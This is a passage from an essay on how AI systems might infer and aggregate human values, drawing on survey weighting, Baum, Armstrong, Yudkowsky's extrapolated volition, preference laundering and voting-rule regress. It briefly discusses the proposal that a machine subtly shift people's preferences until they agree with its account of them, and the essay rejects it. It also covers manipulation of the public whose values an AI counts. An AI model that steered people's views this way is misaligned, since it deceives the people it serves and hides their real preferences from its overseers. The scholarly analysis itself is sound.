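The large country has 60 per cent of the people, the three small countries make up 60 per cent of the countries, and the country with many users has 60 per cent of the users. The majority answer is therefore different under each weighting.

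| What counts equally | Refuse | Write with a label | Write freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 56% | 30.5% | 13.5% |
| Each country | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Each user | 28.8% | 15.2% | 56% |

Real opinions rarely divide so neatly by country, and where people everywhere agree, the weighting makes no difference. Where people disagree, each weighting has a reasonable defence. Counting people equally treats a villager in a large country the same as one in a small country. Counting countries equally protects small nations with distinctive cultures. Counting users gives more influence to those who deal with the chatbot every day, but leaves out people who can't afford it and voters who receive its messages without using it.

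If a survey applies no weights, its recruitment determines how much each group counts. Researchers can correct this afterwards only if enough people from each group took part. India has about 18 per cent of the world's population. If 20 of 1,000 participants lived there, weighting by population would count each of their answers about nine times, and one careless participant could noticeably change the result. If all 20 also read English, weighting would give English readers in India more influence but still leave out everyone else there. The Moral Machine survey has the same problem, because many countries had fewer than 100 responses.

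### Changing the public to change the result

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers how people might influence an AI that follows society's aggregate values. He defines manipulation as any action that changes those values to get a result the manipulator prefers. Some manipulations affect the design of the process that combines people's values, as when developers count only their allies, ask loaded questions or group people to favour one side, as in gerrymandering. Others change the people whose values the process combines.

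Suppose 60 people support one policy and 40 support another. The smaller side could win by persuading 11 opponents to switch, preventing 21 opponents from taking part, or adding 21 supporters. Baum notes that if AI systems ever have standing, someone could add supporters by copying software.

In his most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI that will follow the values of everyone alive. Another country, which has spent its money on weapons, kills the first country's people so that only its own values are left to count. The AI would still work as its designers intended, and its rule of counting only living people's values would have given the attackers a motive.

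Counting everyone who was alive on a fixed date would remove this motive for later killings, but not the effects of earlier ones. Baum points out that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, far more Indigenous people would be alive in the Americas today, and that they tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do. A survey that represented today's population perfectly would still give these values less weight because of past violence.

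Not every manipulation in Baum's sense is bad. The women's suffrage movement changed who counted, and ethics teaching changes what people think. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influences from bad ones. Baum argues that they cannot derive it from society's aggregate values, because the standard helps determine those values. Existing laws would settle many cases, such as murder, which most societies forbid, but he notes that an authoritarian country's laws may not reflect the public's values. After a successful manipulation, the remaining public might also approve of it.

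These examples concern AI systems far more powerful than a chatbot survey. Baum says few such systems exist, and they are mainly for research. But simpler manipulations, such as advertising or disinformation before a consultation, need no new technology. A popular chatbot could also influence the opinions that its developer later surveys, even if nobody planned it.

### Agreement and the case for consultation

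A well-run survey can show how many people accept a proposed rule, which groups disagree and what reasons they give. It can correct a developer's mistaken belief that the public shares the company's view. But it can't show that a popular rule is right. In one prompt from the CoVal study, a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants opposed helping him, even within the law. If they had supported helping him, the survey would have been just as accurate, but discriminating against women would still have been wrong.

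As with the vote for self-driving cars, the best argument for consultation is that it is a fair procedure. If a developer consults nobody, a few employees choose for everyone, and they may not notice how much their own background affects the choice. A sample of 1,000 people in 19 countries is unrepresentative, but it includes many views that a company's staff would probably miss. People who must live with a rule also have a claim to be heard, much as citizens do when a government makes laws.

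Consultation also makes a developer's choices easier to challenge. OpenAI released its data, so outsiders can try a different weighting and see what changes. Because it had consulted people, it also had to explain why it overruled many of them when it rejected tailored political content.

Still, consulting people does not in itself give them power. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI behaviour. This overstates the role of a survey whose results the company can decline to follow. OpenAI also states that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Model Spec, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues for moving power over alignment to specific communities, because the people who now control it tend to build models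 that reinforce their own position.

Baum warns that a biased consultation could serve as cover for a developer, as sham elections do for authoritarian governments. A consultation can therefore be worse than none if it stops people from questioning a decision the developer has already made. A developer could reduce this danger by publishing its questions, its weighting and its grounds for rejecting a result before it collects any answers, and by asking participants to check the final wording. It would still choose the weighting, but could not adjust it after seeing the answers to get the result it wanted.

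## Proposals to let people's own meta-values choose the evidence

Some researchers would let the people whose values the machine infers, rather than its developers, choose the evidence. If a driver doesn't want her speeding to count as evidence of what she values, the machine would leave it out at her request, and the developers wouldn't have to decide whether speeding reveals her true view. The main proposals differ on whether to follow the meta-values she has now or those she would have after learning and thinking more.

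### Armstrong's synthesis of one person's preferences

Stuart Armstrong proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's reward function, and later proposed a way to supply the assumptions needed to infer it. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he says he looks for preferences in people's mental models. Someone deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema pictures the evening with and without the friend, and one version seems better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it involves only a small part of the world.

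A mental model is part of how a brain reaches a decision. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out reading preferences from mental models. Armstrong accepts that treating these models as the person's preferences is still an assumption he has chosen to make. His scheme has five steps:

1. *Collect partial preferences.* The machine looks for the preferences a person already has and those that a short question would bring out. It avoids long conversations, which could create preferences that weren't there before.
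2. *Label and weight them.* Some preferences are about the world, such as wanting less poverty. Others are about the person's own identity, such as wanting to be honest. Others are meta-preferences, Armstrong's term for meta-values. Each gets a weight for how strongly the person holds it, with less weight for views about very unfamiliar situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious.
3. *Generalise them.* The machine groups similar preferences and extends them to new cases. Wanting to see this film with this friend becomes part of a broader view about films and company.
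4. *Combine them.* The machine puts each preference on a scale where the best possible outcome scores 1 and the average outcome scores 0, then applies the weights. It adds up preferences about the world, but combines preferences about identity in a way that protects the least satisfied one.
5. *Apply the meta-preferences.* These raise or lower the weights of other preferences. If they are strong enough, they can also change how the machine combines preferences.

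Treating identity differently in step 4 can change the result. Suppose one life would satisfy a woman's wish to be honest by 10 units and her wish to be kind by 1, while another would satisfy each by 5. Adding the units favours the first life, 11 to 10, but a rule based mainly on the lower number favours the second. Armstrong chose such a rule because he thinks that people's sense of who they are is fragile, and that a large gain in one part of it may not make up for losing another.

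The smoker who disowns his craving illustrates step 5. Suppose the craving has a weight of 6 and his wish for healthy lungs a weight of 4, so smoking wins. If he is determined not to be ruled by cravings, that determination might halve the craving's weight, and health would win by 4 to 3. If he only vaguely dislikes having cravings, the weight might fall to 5, and smoking would still win. Armstrong doesn't want a weak meta-preference to overrule a strong ordinary one automatically.

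Meta-preferences could also reinforce themselves. "I want my values to be simple" is itself a simple value, so a machine that acted on it might keep giving it more weight. Armstrong avoids this by ranking the meta-preferences and letting each one affect only those below it. He does not solve the case of a preference that refers to itself.

Where a person has no strong meta-preferences, Armstrong's own defaults apply. This will happen often, since few people have considered how a machine should combine their preferences. He expects small differences in the defaults to change what the machine does but not how good the result is. For example, someone may be torn between maximising total and average well-being. A powerful machine might create a very different future if it weighted them 45 to 55 instead of 50 to 50, but Armstrong thinks the person would find either future about equally acceptable.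 This expectation is hard to test because, as he notes, there is no known right answer to compare the results with.

The scheme corrects factual mistakes but not moral ones. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy, the machine records his wish to be happy and steers him away from dating that person. It also records any cruel wishes he has that don't depend on a factual mistake.

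Armstrong also expects most people to reject any list of values that a machine tells them is theirs. Their rejection expresses a meta-preference that no such list can satisfy. He has suggested involving people in building the list, and also that the machine might subtly shift their preferences towards a result that seemed safe. The second remedy would defeat the purpose of the scheme, because if the machine caused a person to agree with its description of her, her agreement is no evidence that the description is correct.

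### Whether the machine would have to learn philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety and philosophy, doubts that a machine could carry out this scheme without learning to do philosophy. If someone values "positive conscious experience", for example, the machine can't generalise that value without deciding which physical systems have such experiences, a question philosophers haven't settled. Armstrong agreed that machine learning can't yet do this. He sees it as part of the separate problem of working out what people's concepts refer to.

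Dai's other example is the philosopher William MacAskill, who tries to work out his values by philosophical reasoning. His main meta-preference is roughly "count whatever good reasoning would lead me to". A machine can't follow this without knowing what good reasoning is, so learning his meta-preferences seems to require learning his method of reasoning. Copying his past arguments wouldn't be enough, because the machine would have to judge new ones.

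Armstrong replied that a machine could simulate MacAskill until he was satisfied with a method, or search for a description of one that he would accept. Armstrong thought his own scheme would more likely produce something that MacAskill would find understandable, though somewhat improvised. He is content with this because he wants an adequate result and doubts that a best one exists.

Dai is unsure whether a best one exists. If there is a true moral theory and most people's meta-preferences lead away from it, a machine that follows those meta-preferences could waste most of the future's potential. Armstrong answered that he would give bad meta-preferences less weight than ordinary preferences, and that if anyone found strong evidence for a moral theory, telling people about it would change their preferences. The first answer requires someone to decide which meta-preferences are bad. The second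 helps only if people respond well to evidence, which Dai doubts. He would prefer to delay any permanent choice of values until people understand philosophical reasoning better.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

An older proposal would have the machine follow the wishes people would have after much more thought. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to have box B. A machine would extrapolate people's volition by predicting what they would want under four changes:

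- **They knew more.** Fred would know where the diamond is.
- **They thought faster.** Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would find the simpler method that another week's thought would have shown her.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. The machine doesn't count the plan as part of his volition.
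- **They had grown up further together.** The prediction includes how people would influence one another, because nobody forms their values alone.

The machine would check whether Fred wants a given desire to count before predicting what he would choose. His meta-values therefore help select the evidence, as in Armstrong's scheme.

Yudkowsky would include everyone alive when the process starts. He argues that programmers deserve no more say than anyone else, and that including everyone gives people less reason to fight over the design. To test this, he imagines advising terrorists who are building a powerful AI and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. They wouldn't agree to leave out their religion, but they might agree to include all of humanity and to look beyond their present opinions, since they would want their enemies to do the same. He concludes that he should follow this advice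 himself. The people included at the start could later decide whether to include chimpanzees.

If people's extrapolated wishes still conflict, Yudkowsky would consider how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people hold it. A weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen, especially when the wishes come from future selves whom we could hardly understand. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

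Where the result depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet, the machine should keep the options open. If it can't predict people's wishes well enough, it should ask a programmer, wait or shut down safely rather than guess. This caution makes sense for irreversible decisions, but waiting isn't always neutral. If the residents of the council's street would still disagree however long they reflected, waiting would leave the street open to cars, which is option A.

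Yudkowsky presents all this as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace. In the same essay, he partly withdraws his rules for settling conflicts, because a rule that required compromise from the start could be almost impossible to remove. He offers no formula for strength or confusion and no evidence that people would converge. He acknowledges that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

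Armstrong has a different worry about extrapolation. He imagines becoming more compassionate in steps, with each new self choosing the next. He comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally wants to remove humans because they damage mountains. Each self approves of the next step, but his original self would be appalled by the result. Armstrong therefore stays close to what people want now, while a machine following Yudkowsky's plan would treat distance from the present self as a reason for caution. Armstrong's approach has the opposite risk, because it may record a prejudice as one of a person's values when that person would have abandoned it after more thought.

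### Ideal advisers and the reason for idealising

Philosophers had long used similar ideas to explain what is good for one person. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, though the marriage would fail, and a man who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want any, though he would love it. On full-information theories, what is good for these people depends on what they would want if they knew what each option was like.

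Defenders of such theories include Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. In 1979 Brandt proposed testing a desire by having the person repeatedly and vividly imagine the relevant facts, and keeping the desire only if it survived. Railton's version asks what a fully informed version of you would want you to want in your actual position. A fully informed traveller has no use for a guidebook, but would want her uninformed self to carry one. Philosophers call these ideal-advisor theories because the informed self advises the actual one. They are less ambitious than Yudkowsky's plan, which also changes people's characters and combines the wishes of all humanity.

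In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch questions whether supporters of these theories can justify correcting anyone's desires. As Sobel explains, the theories are subjectivist, meaning that a thing is good for someone because she has the right sort of desire for it. Enoch compares correcting desires to replacing a watch's battery. We replace the battery because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why we should correct those desires first. If we do it to reach the right answer, then something other than her desires seems to make the answer right.

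Subjectivists could reply that idealised desires give more plausible results, as in the pineapple case. Enoch objects that many theories could be built to give the same results, so a theory needs further support. Subjectivists could also point out that we already trust people's desires more when those people are well informed. Enoch thinks we do this because we assume there are independent facts about value and that information helps people to find them. He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat theories that openly revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel notes that this weakens Enoch's conclusion, since Brandt, Railton and others offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

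Sobel's own answer is that information lets people respond to an option as it really is. Researchers testing which flavour of ice cream someone likes best might have her cleanse her palate between samples and vary their order. They need no view about which flavour ought to win, because they only want her to react to the ice cream and not to lingering toothpaste.

This is a good reason to tell residents how noisy each version of the street would be, but not to make them more patient or less hateful before asking them, since neither change gives them a more accurate picture of the street. Yudkowsky justifies such changes by appealing to people's own wish to be better. That works for Fred, who already thinks hatred is wrong, but it gives the machine no reason to remove hatred from someone who is happy to hate.

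### Preferences about other people's lives

Hatred becomes a larger problem when a machine combines several people's preferences, because some of those preferences concern how others live. Armstrong starts by weighting each person's utilities and adding them up, but a large group that wanted everyone to follow its religion could then outweigh those who didn't. The machine could ignore all preferences about other people, but it would then also ignore the wish that strangers be free from oppression.

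Armstrong leans towards a compromise that removes only anti-altruistic preferences, meaning wishes for others to suffer. People could still support punishment that deters crime or satisfies a victim, but not suffering imposed for the sake of abstract justice. He thinks most people might accept this in a negotiation, because they usually care more about running their own lives than about controlling other people's.

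He admits the boundary is unclear. Someone who enjoys winning at chess partly enjoys the other player's defeat, and wanting higher status is close to wanting others to have less. In the podcast, he suggests allowing mild cases like chess and excluding extreme ones, such as wanting someone lowered into boiling acid.

Kind preferences also need special treatment, because simply adding up everyone's preferences puts generous people at a disadvantage. Suppose Ann and Ben each have one unit of influence. Ann uses all of hers on her own welfare, while Ben divides his equally between her welfare and his. Ann's welfare then counts for 1.5 and Ben's for 0.5. Armstrong would correct for this by moving Ben's concern for others into the values of humanity as a whole and giving his personal preferences extra weight.

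Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding utilities, argued in 1977 that utilitarians should ignore preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarians help people satisfy their preferences out of goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't require helping him to hurt another. This filter doesn't depend on anyone's meta-values, so it excludes sadistic preferences even if the sadist approves of them.

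A filter like this can overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose the council could remove two neighbours' parking spaces. Each would lose 1 unit from losing a space but gain 2 from spite at the other's loss, so both favour removal. If the council ignores the spite, it counts only the losses and leaves the spaces alone. The Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem can therefore hold only for the filtered preferences.

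The political theorist Robert Goodin called such filtering "laundering preferences" in 1986. He distinguished it from limits on outcomes, such as a right that no majority can override. A right can protect someone from one kind of harm, but malice towards her could still affect every decision the right doesn't cover. Goodin also argued that laundering can respect people's own preferences about which of their preferences should count. For example, a juror who dislikes the defendant may want the court to disregard that feeling.

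Meddlesome preferences concern other people's private lives but need not be malicious. They cause what Amartya Sen called the liberal paradox. His 1970 example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

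Sen gives each person control over his own reading. Prude prefers nobody reading the book to reading it himself, so society should rank "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd prefers reading it to nobody reading it, so society should rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so the Pareto condition puts "Prude" above "Lewd", which completes a cycle. Whatever society chooses, it either overrides someone's control over his own reading or rejects an option that both people prefer.

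In 1976 Sen proposed a solution based on meta-values. Lewd may want Prude to read the book but think that this wish shouldn't count, because what Prude reads is none of his business. If society leaves out that preference, the Pareto condition no longer applies between Prude reading the book and Lewd reading it, so the cycle disappears and Lewd reads the book. Sen showed that one person who respects others' rights in this way is enough to avoid the conflict. If everyone insisted that their meddlesome preferences should count, someone else would have to choose between individual rights and the Pareto condition.

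### Values with a suspect origin

Values can also be filtered by their origin. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider arguments that natural selection gave us some of our values for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Philosophers have argued that learning the evolutionary origin of selfish values, the desire for retribution and the preference for our own species similarly undermines our reasons for holding them.

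Such arguments could lead a machine to exclude an undermined value from its evidence for everyone, or to exclude people whose preferences depend heavily on hostility towards outsiders. The machine might also have to start counting the preferences of digital minds, if people ignored them only because their ancestors evolved to cooperate with other humans. People could also choose to have their values filtered in this way. Anyone who wants a machine to use the best available evidence about her values has indirectly asked it to consider the evolutionary origins of those values.

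Dale and Saad acknowledge that these arguments are very controversial. One objection is that the arguments would also discredit beliefs we have good reason to keep, since evolution influenced those too. A machine that rejected every tribal instinct might stop caring about friends and family. Dale and Saad therefore want machines to err on the side of changing too little, and suggest giving power to a group of AI systems that have different philosophical views and can act only when most or all of them agree. If people's attitudes determine what is valuable, a value's evolutionary origin is also a weaker reason to discard it, because there may be no independent truth that evolution could have led us away from. Dale and Saad argue that even views of this kind may not avoid the problem entirely.

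### Dropping or replacing a disowned preference

When people disown a preference, the machine still needs a rule for whether and how to count them. On the council's street, 60 residents prefer A, which leaves the street open to cars, and 40 prefer B, which widens the pavements. Suppose the council inferred the views of 15 of the 60 from their habit of driving to the shops. Those 15 disown the habit as evidence and, on reflection, prefer B.

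| What the council does with the 15 | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the habit | 60 | 40 | A |
| Drops their data | 45 | 40 | A |
| Replaces their data with their view on reflection | 45 | 55 | B |

Filters like Harsanyi's drop data, while ideal-advisor theories and Yudkowsky's plan replace it. Dropping data requires no prediction, but it leaves the 15 with no influence on this choice, although they live on the street and have a view. Replacing data lets their views count fully but depends on knowing what they would think. If the council had merely predicted their views, B would be the true majority choice only if at least 11 of the 15 would in fact prefer it.

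The council could also count the reflective views at a reduced weight, perhaps because it was less sure of them. B would win if each of them counted for more than a third of an ordinary vote.

Following the residents' meta-values would mean asking the 15 which treatment they want. If six asked the council to replace their data and nine asked it to drop theirs, B would win by 46 to 45. But someone who says "don't judge me by my driving" may never have considered the difference between replacing data and dropping it. The machine would then use its default, which here would determine what happens to the street.

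## Whether selecting the evidence can be purely descriptive

When residents haven't said whether a machine should drop or replace evidence they disown, a default that someone else chose can decide what happens to their street. Cases like this suggest that selecting evidence about values always takes a normative judgement. The arguments for that conclusion support three separate claims, which are easy to run together:

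- **Inference needs assumptions.** Data don't reveal what a person values unless the researcher adds assumptions about how people choose.
- **Several aggregates can all be accurate.** Different people, measurements and rules give different values for a group, and something has to choose among them.
- **Action needs an "ought".** Even an undisputed account of what people value doesn't imply that a machine should act on it.

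Any of these could be true without the others. If a perfect brain scanner recorded what every resident values, inference would need no further assumptions, but the council would still have to choose between majority voting, which leaves the street open to cars (option A), and the Borda count, which widens the pavements (option B). If all the residents wanted to stop refugees from moving in, every measurement and every rule would give the same result, but the council could still ask whether it ought to act on it.

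Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that any reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour, supports only the claim about inference. Hadfield-Menell gives a practical version of that claim in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). He says that the more a system assumes about how the data relate to the right thing to do, the faster it learns people's preferences, but the more likely it is to make a mistake it can't later correct.

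The claim about action is Hume's point that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" alone. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies it to machines that learn morality from examples. He argues that each way of building such a machine still requires someone to make a choice. If the machine imitates a moral expert, someone must identify the expert. If it infers values from many people's behaviour, someone must decide whose behaviour to include. If it is produced by a simulated evolution that keeps whichever agents seem most moral, someone must say what makes one agent more moral than another. Gabriel adds that what people do or believe could be mistaken.

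Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, makes a similar point about RLHF by comparing it to weighing. Scales measure an object's actual mass, whereas RLHF produces something more like a device that can be trained to match any opinion about mass, since the model learns whatever its trainers think about morality. Sharadin also criticises developers for training systems on moral values before other kinds, such as humour or musical taste, when there may be no clear line between them. He concludes that developers can't remain neutral about values.

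### Why designers cannot delegate the first choice

The claim that several aggregates can all be accurate bears most directly on the choice of evidence, and Baum gives the main argument for it. A process for combining people's views can address standing, measurement and aggregation, but how it does so depends on how its designers set it up. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, a machine that surveys people about who should count must already have a set of people to survey, a wording for the questions and a rule for tallying the answers. Baum concludes that designers can't "let the AI figure it out".

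A system that learns from people weights their views in some way, even if its designers never decided how. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, and a vocal minority soon taught it to produce obscenities. Baum notes that there is no sign that Microsoft meant Tay to have a method for combining moral views. Tay still had one, which gave the most influence to the people who wrote to it most often.

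Asking what people would think after reflection raises the same choices. A designer has to decide whether people reflect alone or in groups, for how long, and what to do with any contradictions that remain. Not everyone agrees that reflection helps. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks Benatar's views before he studied the question were probably better. Someone convinced by Benatar's reasoning would prefer his later views, so a designer who treats either set of views as better evidence takes a side in that disagreement.

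Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, find the same difficulty in economists' attempts to clean up preference data. Some economists leave out choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction, and others appeal to people's meta-values. Edelman and colleagues point out that a researcher can't determine from preferences alone which conditions are ancillary or how much information is enough.

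Baum's argument shows that designers must make some choices before the process starts, but not how much those choices matter. They would matter little if designers could then use people's meta-values to correct them, so that every reasonable starting point led to the same result.

### Who votes on who votes

Political theorists call the difficulty about standing the boundary problem. In 1983 Frederick Whelan argued that a democracy can't choose its own electorate democratically, because any vote on the question already requires an electorate. Baum notes the parallel with machines in a footnote.

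On the council's street, the result depends on which electorate the council starts with. Suppose the 100 adults vote on whether the 25 children should have a say, and the children are kept out by 60 votes to 40. If all 125 people vote and every child is in favour, the children get their say by 65 votes to 60. Each electorate votes to keep itself as it is, so further votes won't correct the initial choice.

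A popular answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In 2007 Robert Goodin pointed out that whom a decision affects depends on what people decide. The next street would get more traffic only if the road were narrowed, so the council can't tell whether the neighbours there have a claim to vote until the vote is over. Goodin concluded that the principle should cover everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which comes close to giving everyone a vote on nearly everything.

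That conclusion suits AI systems with worldwide effects better than it suits a street, but it also covers people who don't exist yet. Baum observes that nobody can survey future generations, so someone living now would have to represent them, and designers would have to choose who. Future people could vastly outnumber the living, so the choice of representative could determine the result.

Gustaf Arrhenius, whose 2005 paper Baum cites, treats who should take part as a question for the moral theory behind democracy. He avoids the circle by accepting that the answer is normative, since a moral argument about who should vote doesn't need an electorate.

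### Whether the regress converges

Appealing to meta-values leads to a similar regress. If people's values conflict, a machine can consult their views about which values should count. If those views conflict, it can consult their views about which of those views should count, and so on.

A person's younger and older selves can also each favour their own evidence, like the two electorates on the street. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that people's values sometimes change through drift or deliberate choice, without the later values being better informed. A woman might want a machine to trust her youthful idealism when she is 20 and her experience when she is 40.

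Social choice theorists have studied a precise version of the regress, in which a group votes on its voting rule. They usually assume that people care only about results, so each person ranks the rules by the outcomes they produce. In 2000 Semih Koray called a rule self-selective if it chooses itself whenever a group uses it to pick from a list of rules that includes it. He proved that, among rules that treat all options alike and choose an option whenever everyone ranks it first, only dictatorship is self-selective.

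In the street example, the Borda count, an ordinary voting rule, fails Koray's test. Majority voting picks A and the Borda count picks B, so the 60 adults who rank the options A, B, C prefer majority voting, and the 40 who rank them B, C, A prefer the Borda count. When the choice is between only these two rules, the Borda count picks the one more adults prefer, so it selects majority voting over itself.

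Now suppose someone adds a perverse rule that chooses the option with the fewest first choices, which is C. The 60 rank the rules in the order majority voting, Borda count, perverse rule. The 40 rank them in the order Borda count, perverse rule, majority voting. These rankings match their rankings of A, B and C, so each rule now selects itself.

| Rules on the list | Majority voting selects | Borda count selects | What happens to the street |
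|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting and Borda count | Majority voting | Majority voting | A, whichever rule the council starts with |
| Majority voting, Borda count and the perverse rule | Majority voting | Borda count | A or B, depending on where the council starts |

Further rounds of voting change nothing in either case. The regress converges with the short list but never with the long one, so whoever draws up the list of rules can determine the result.

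One could object that nobody would list the perverse rule. In 2008 Koray and Arkadii Slinko showed that some rules other than dictatorship become self-selective if a constitution first excludes inefficient rules, meaning those that can pick an option when everyone prefers another. This would exclude the perverse rule, because every resident prefers B to C. But excluding inefficient rules doesn't guarantee convergence. If the list contains majority voting and the rule that helps whoever is worst off, each selects itself. Majority voting does so because 60 people prefer its result, and the worst-off rule does so because the least happy residents do better under B than under A.

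Koray's theorem is also weaker evidence against voting on rules than it may seem, because self-selection isn't clearly desirable. Dictatorship is self-selecting, and the perverse rule selects itself in this example. A group could reasonably prefer a rule that sometimes selects another rule.

Takahiro Suzuki and Masahide Horita asked how often the regress ends with every rule leading to the same outcome. They found that this is very likely in a large group choosing among three common rules: counting first choices, counting last choices and the Borda count. Their calculation assumes that people judge rules only by their results and that every ranking of the options is equally likely. The first row of the table shows one way this can happen, since most voting rules reduce to a majority vote when there are only two options. But real opinions come in blocs, and the blocs of 60 and 40 on the street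 prevent convergence when the list is unfavourable.

The regress can also converge when people set one another's influence, as participants did in the Pittsburgh food charity. In an invented example, a charity's staff think they should have 60 per cent of the influence and clients 40, while the clients would give the staff 30 and themselves 70. If the two groups' suggestions count equally, the staff get 45 per cent. Using these new shares to weight the same suggestions gives the staff 43.5 per cent, and repeating the step brings their share to about 42.9 per cent. Starting with all the influence in the staff's hands leads to the same figure, so the designer's first choice does not affect the final shares.

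This is the best kind of case for letting meta-values choose the evidence, but it depends on both groups being willing to share, because the calculation gives more influence to whichever group concedes least. If the staff had claimed 100 per cent, they would have gained influence at each step, as the clients kept giving some away and got none back. The calculation would still have converged, but the clients would have ended with nothing.

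### When people care about the rule itself

All these results assume that people judge a rule only by its outcome. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) drops that assumption and shows that there may then be no best rule to converge on. It represents each person's view as a test of the outcome, the rule or both, which a decision passes or fails.

Their example also works for a street, where the council will soon learn whether most residents want the road open or closed. Maya accepts whichever decision most residents want. Omar accepts only a council that keeps roads open whatever residents want, and Ruth accepts only one that closes them regardless.

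| Rule | Who accepts if most want it open | Who accepts if most want it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Always open | Maya and Omar | Omar |
| Always closed | Ruth | Maya and Ruth |
| Follow the majority | Maya | Maya |

"Always open" has the most support in one situation and "always closed" in the other. If the council waited for the result and then announced whichever rule was more popular, it would be following the majority, which neither Omar nor Ruth accepts. Abramowitz and Mattei call this kind of announcement a deception because it misleads people about what the council would have done if opinion had gone the other way.

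In 2005, Franz Dietrich proposed a method for groups that disagree about procedure. Each person names the rule they consider right, and the group adopts the outcome that the largest number of those rules would produce. This works if people only want the outcome their own rule would have given. It can fail if they care which rule the group used, and Dietrich's count is itself a rule that the participants may not have named.

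Even with complete convergence, a normative choice would remain, though it would matter less. Someone must still choose which starting points to try, since a rule that gives all power to the designer also converges, on whatever the designer wants. Agreement at the end of the process isn't enough to justify the process either, since an electorate of men could have kept voting to exclude women.

### The case for description

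There are several ways to argue that a normative choice is avoidable. The most ambitious is naturalism, the view that moral facts are ordinary facts that we can investigate like any others. On one version, being right is the same thing as being what people would endorse under suitable conditions, just as water is the same thing as H₂O. A researcher who found out what people would endorse would then have found out what is right, and would need no further normative judgement to act on the result.

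Naturalists can accept Gabriel's point that people could be mistaken, because someone's present opinion may differ from what they would endorse under better conditions. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that whatever natural fact we name, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Naturalists can reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though the two are identical.

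The difficulty is deciding which conditions are "suitable". Suppose the residents would endorse A after a week of thinking alone and B after a year of discussion. Naturalists must say which endorsement constitutes rightness, and asking the residents won't help if their answers also depend on the conditions. A naturalist could reply that we should pick the conditions that best explain how people use moral language and correct their moral mistakes, just as scientists identified temperature with molecular motion because this explained how heat behaves.

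This is a serious reply, and if it succeeds, there is a fact about which evidence counts. But it wouldn't show that a designer can avoid judging what ought to count, only that this judgement is itself a very controversial judgement of fact. A designer who relied on the reply would be depending on a disputed theory of morality being true, and would still have to discover the right conditions.

A more modest response is only to describe, by reporting the result of each rule for the street with and without the children. Choosing which results to report takes judgement, but it needn't be moral judgement, since a mapmaker also chooses what to show according to what readers want to know. This defence works for a survey but not for a machine that acts, because a self-driving car can display two recommended speeds but must drive at one of them. The designer could let the passenger choose, but that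 is itself a decision about standing.

The most practical response is that a choice needs no defence if it doesn't change the result. Baum grants this for aggregation, which he calls irrelevant wherever measurement finds a consensus. A designer could test for this by trying every combination of choices, which would be 60 combinations for 3 definitions of standing, 4 measurements and 5 aggregation rules. If a car should stop for a child in the road under all 60, the designer doesn't need to defend a particular rule, such as the Borda count, first. If 31 combinations lead to one driving speed and 29 to another, the choice needs a defence, and the designer can use the test results to see which differences are responsible.

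This test could settle many everyday cases. Someone must still decide which combinations are reasonable enough to include, but that is easier than picking the best one, and people often agree on which combinations are absurd even when they disagree on which is best. The test can't show that the machine should act on a unanimous result, such as the residents' shared wish to keep refugees out.

### Making the choice legitimately

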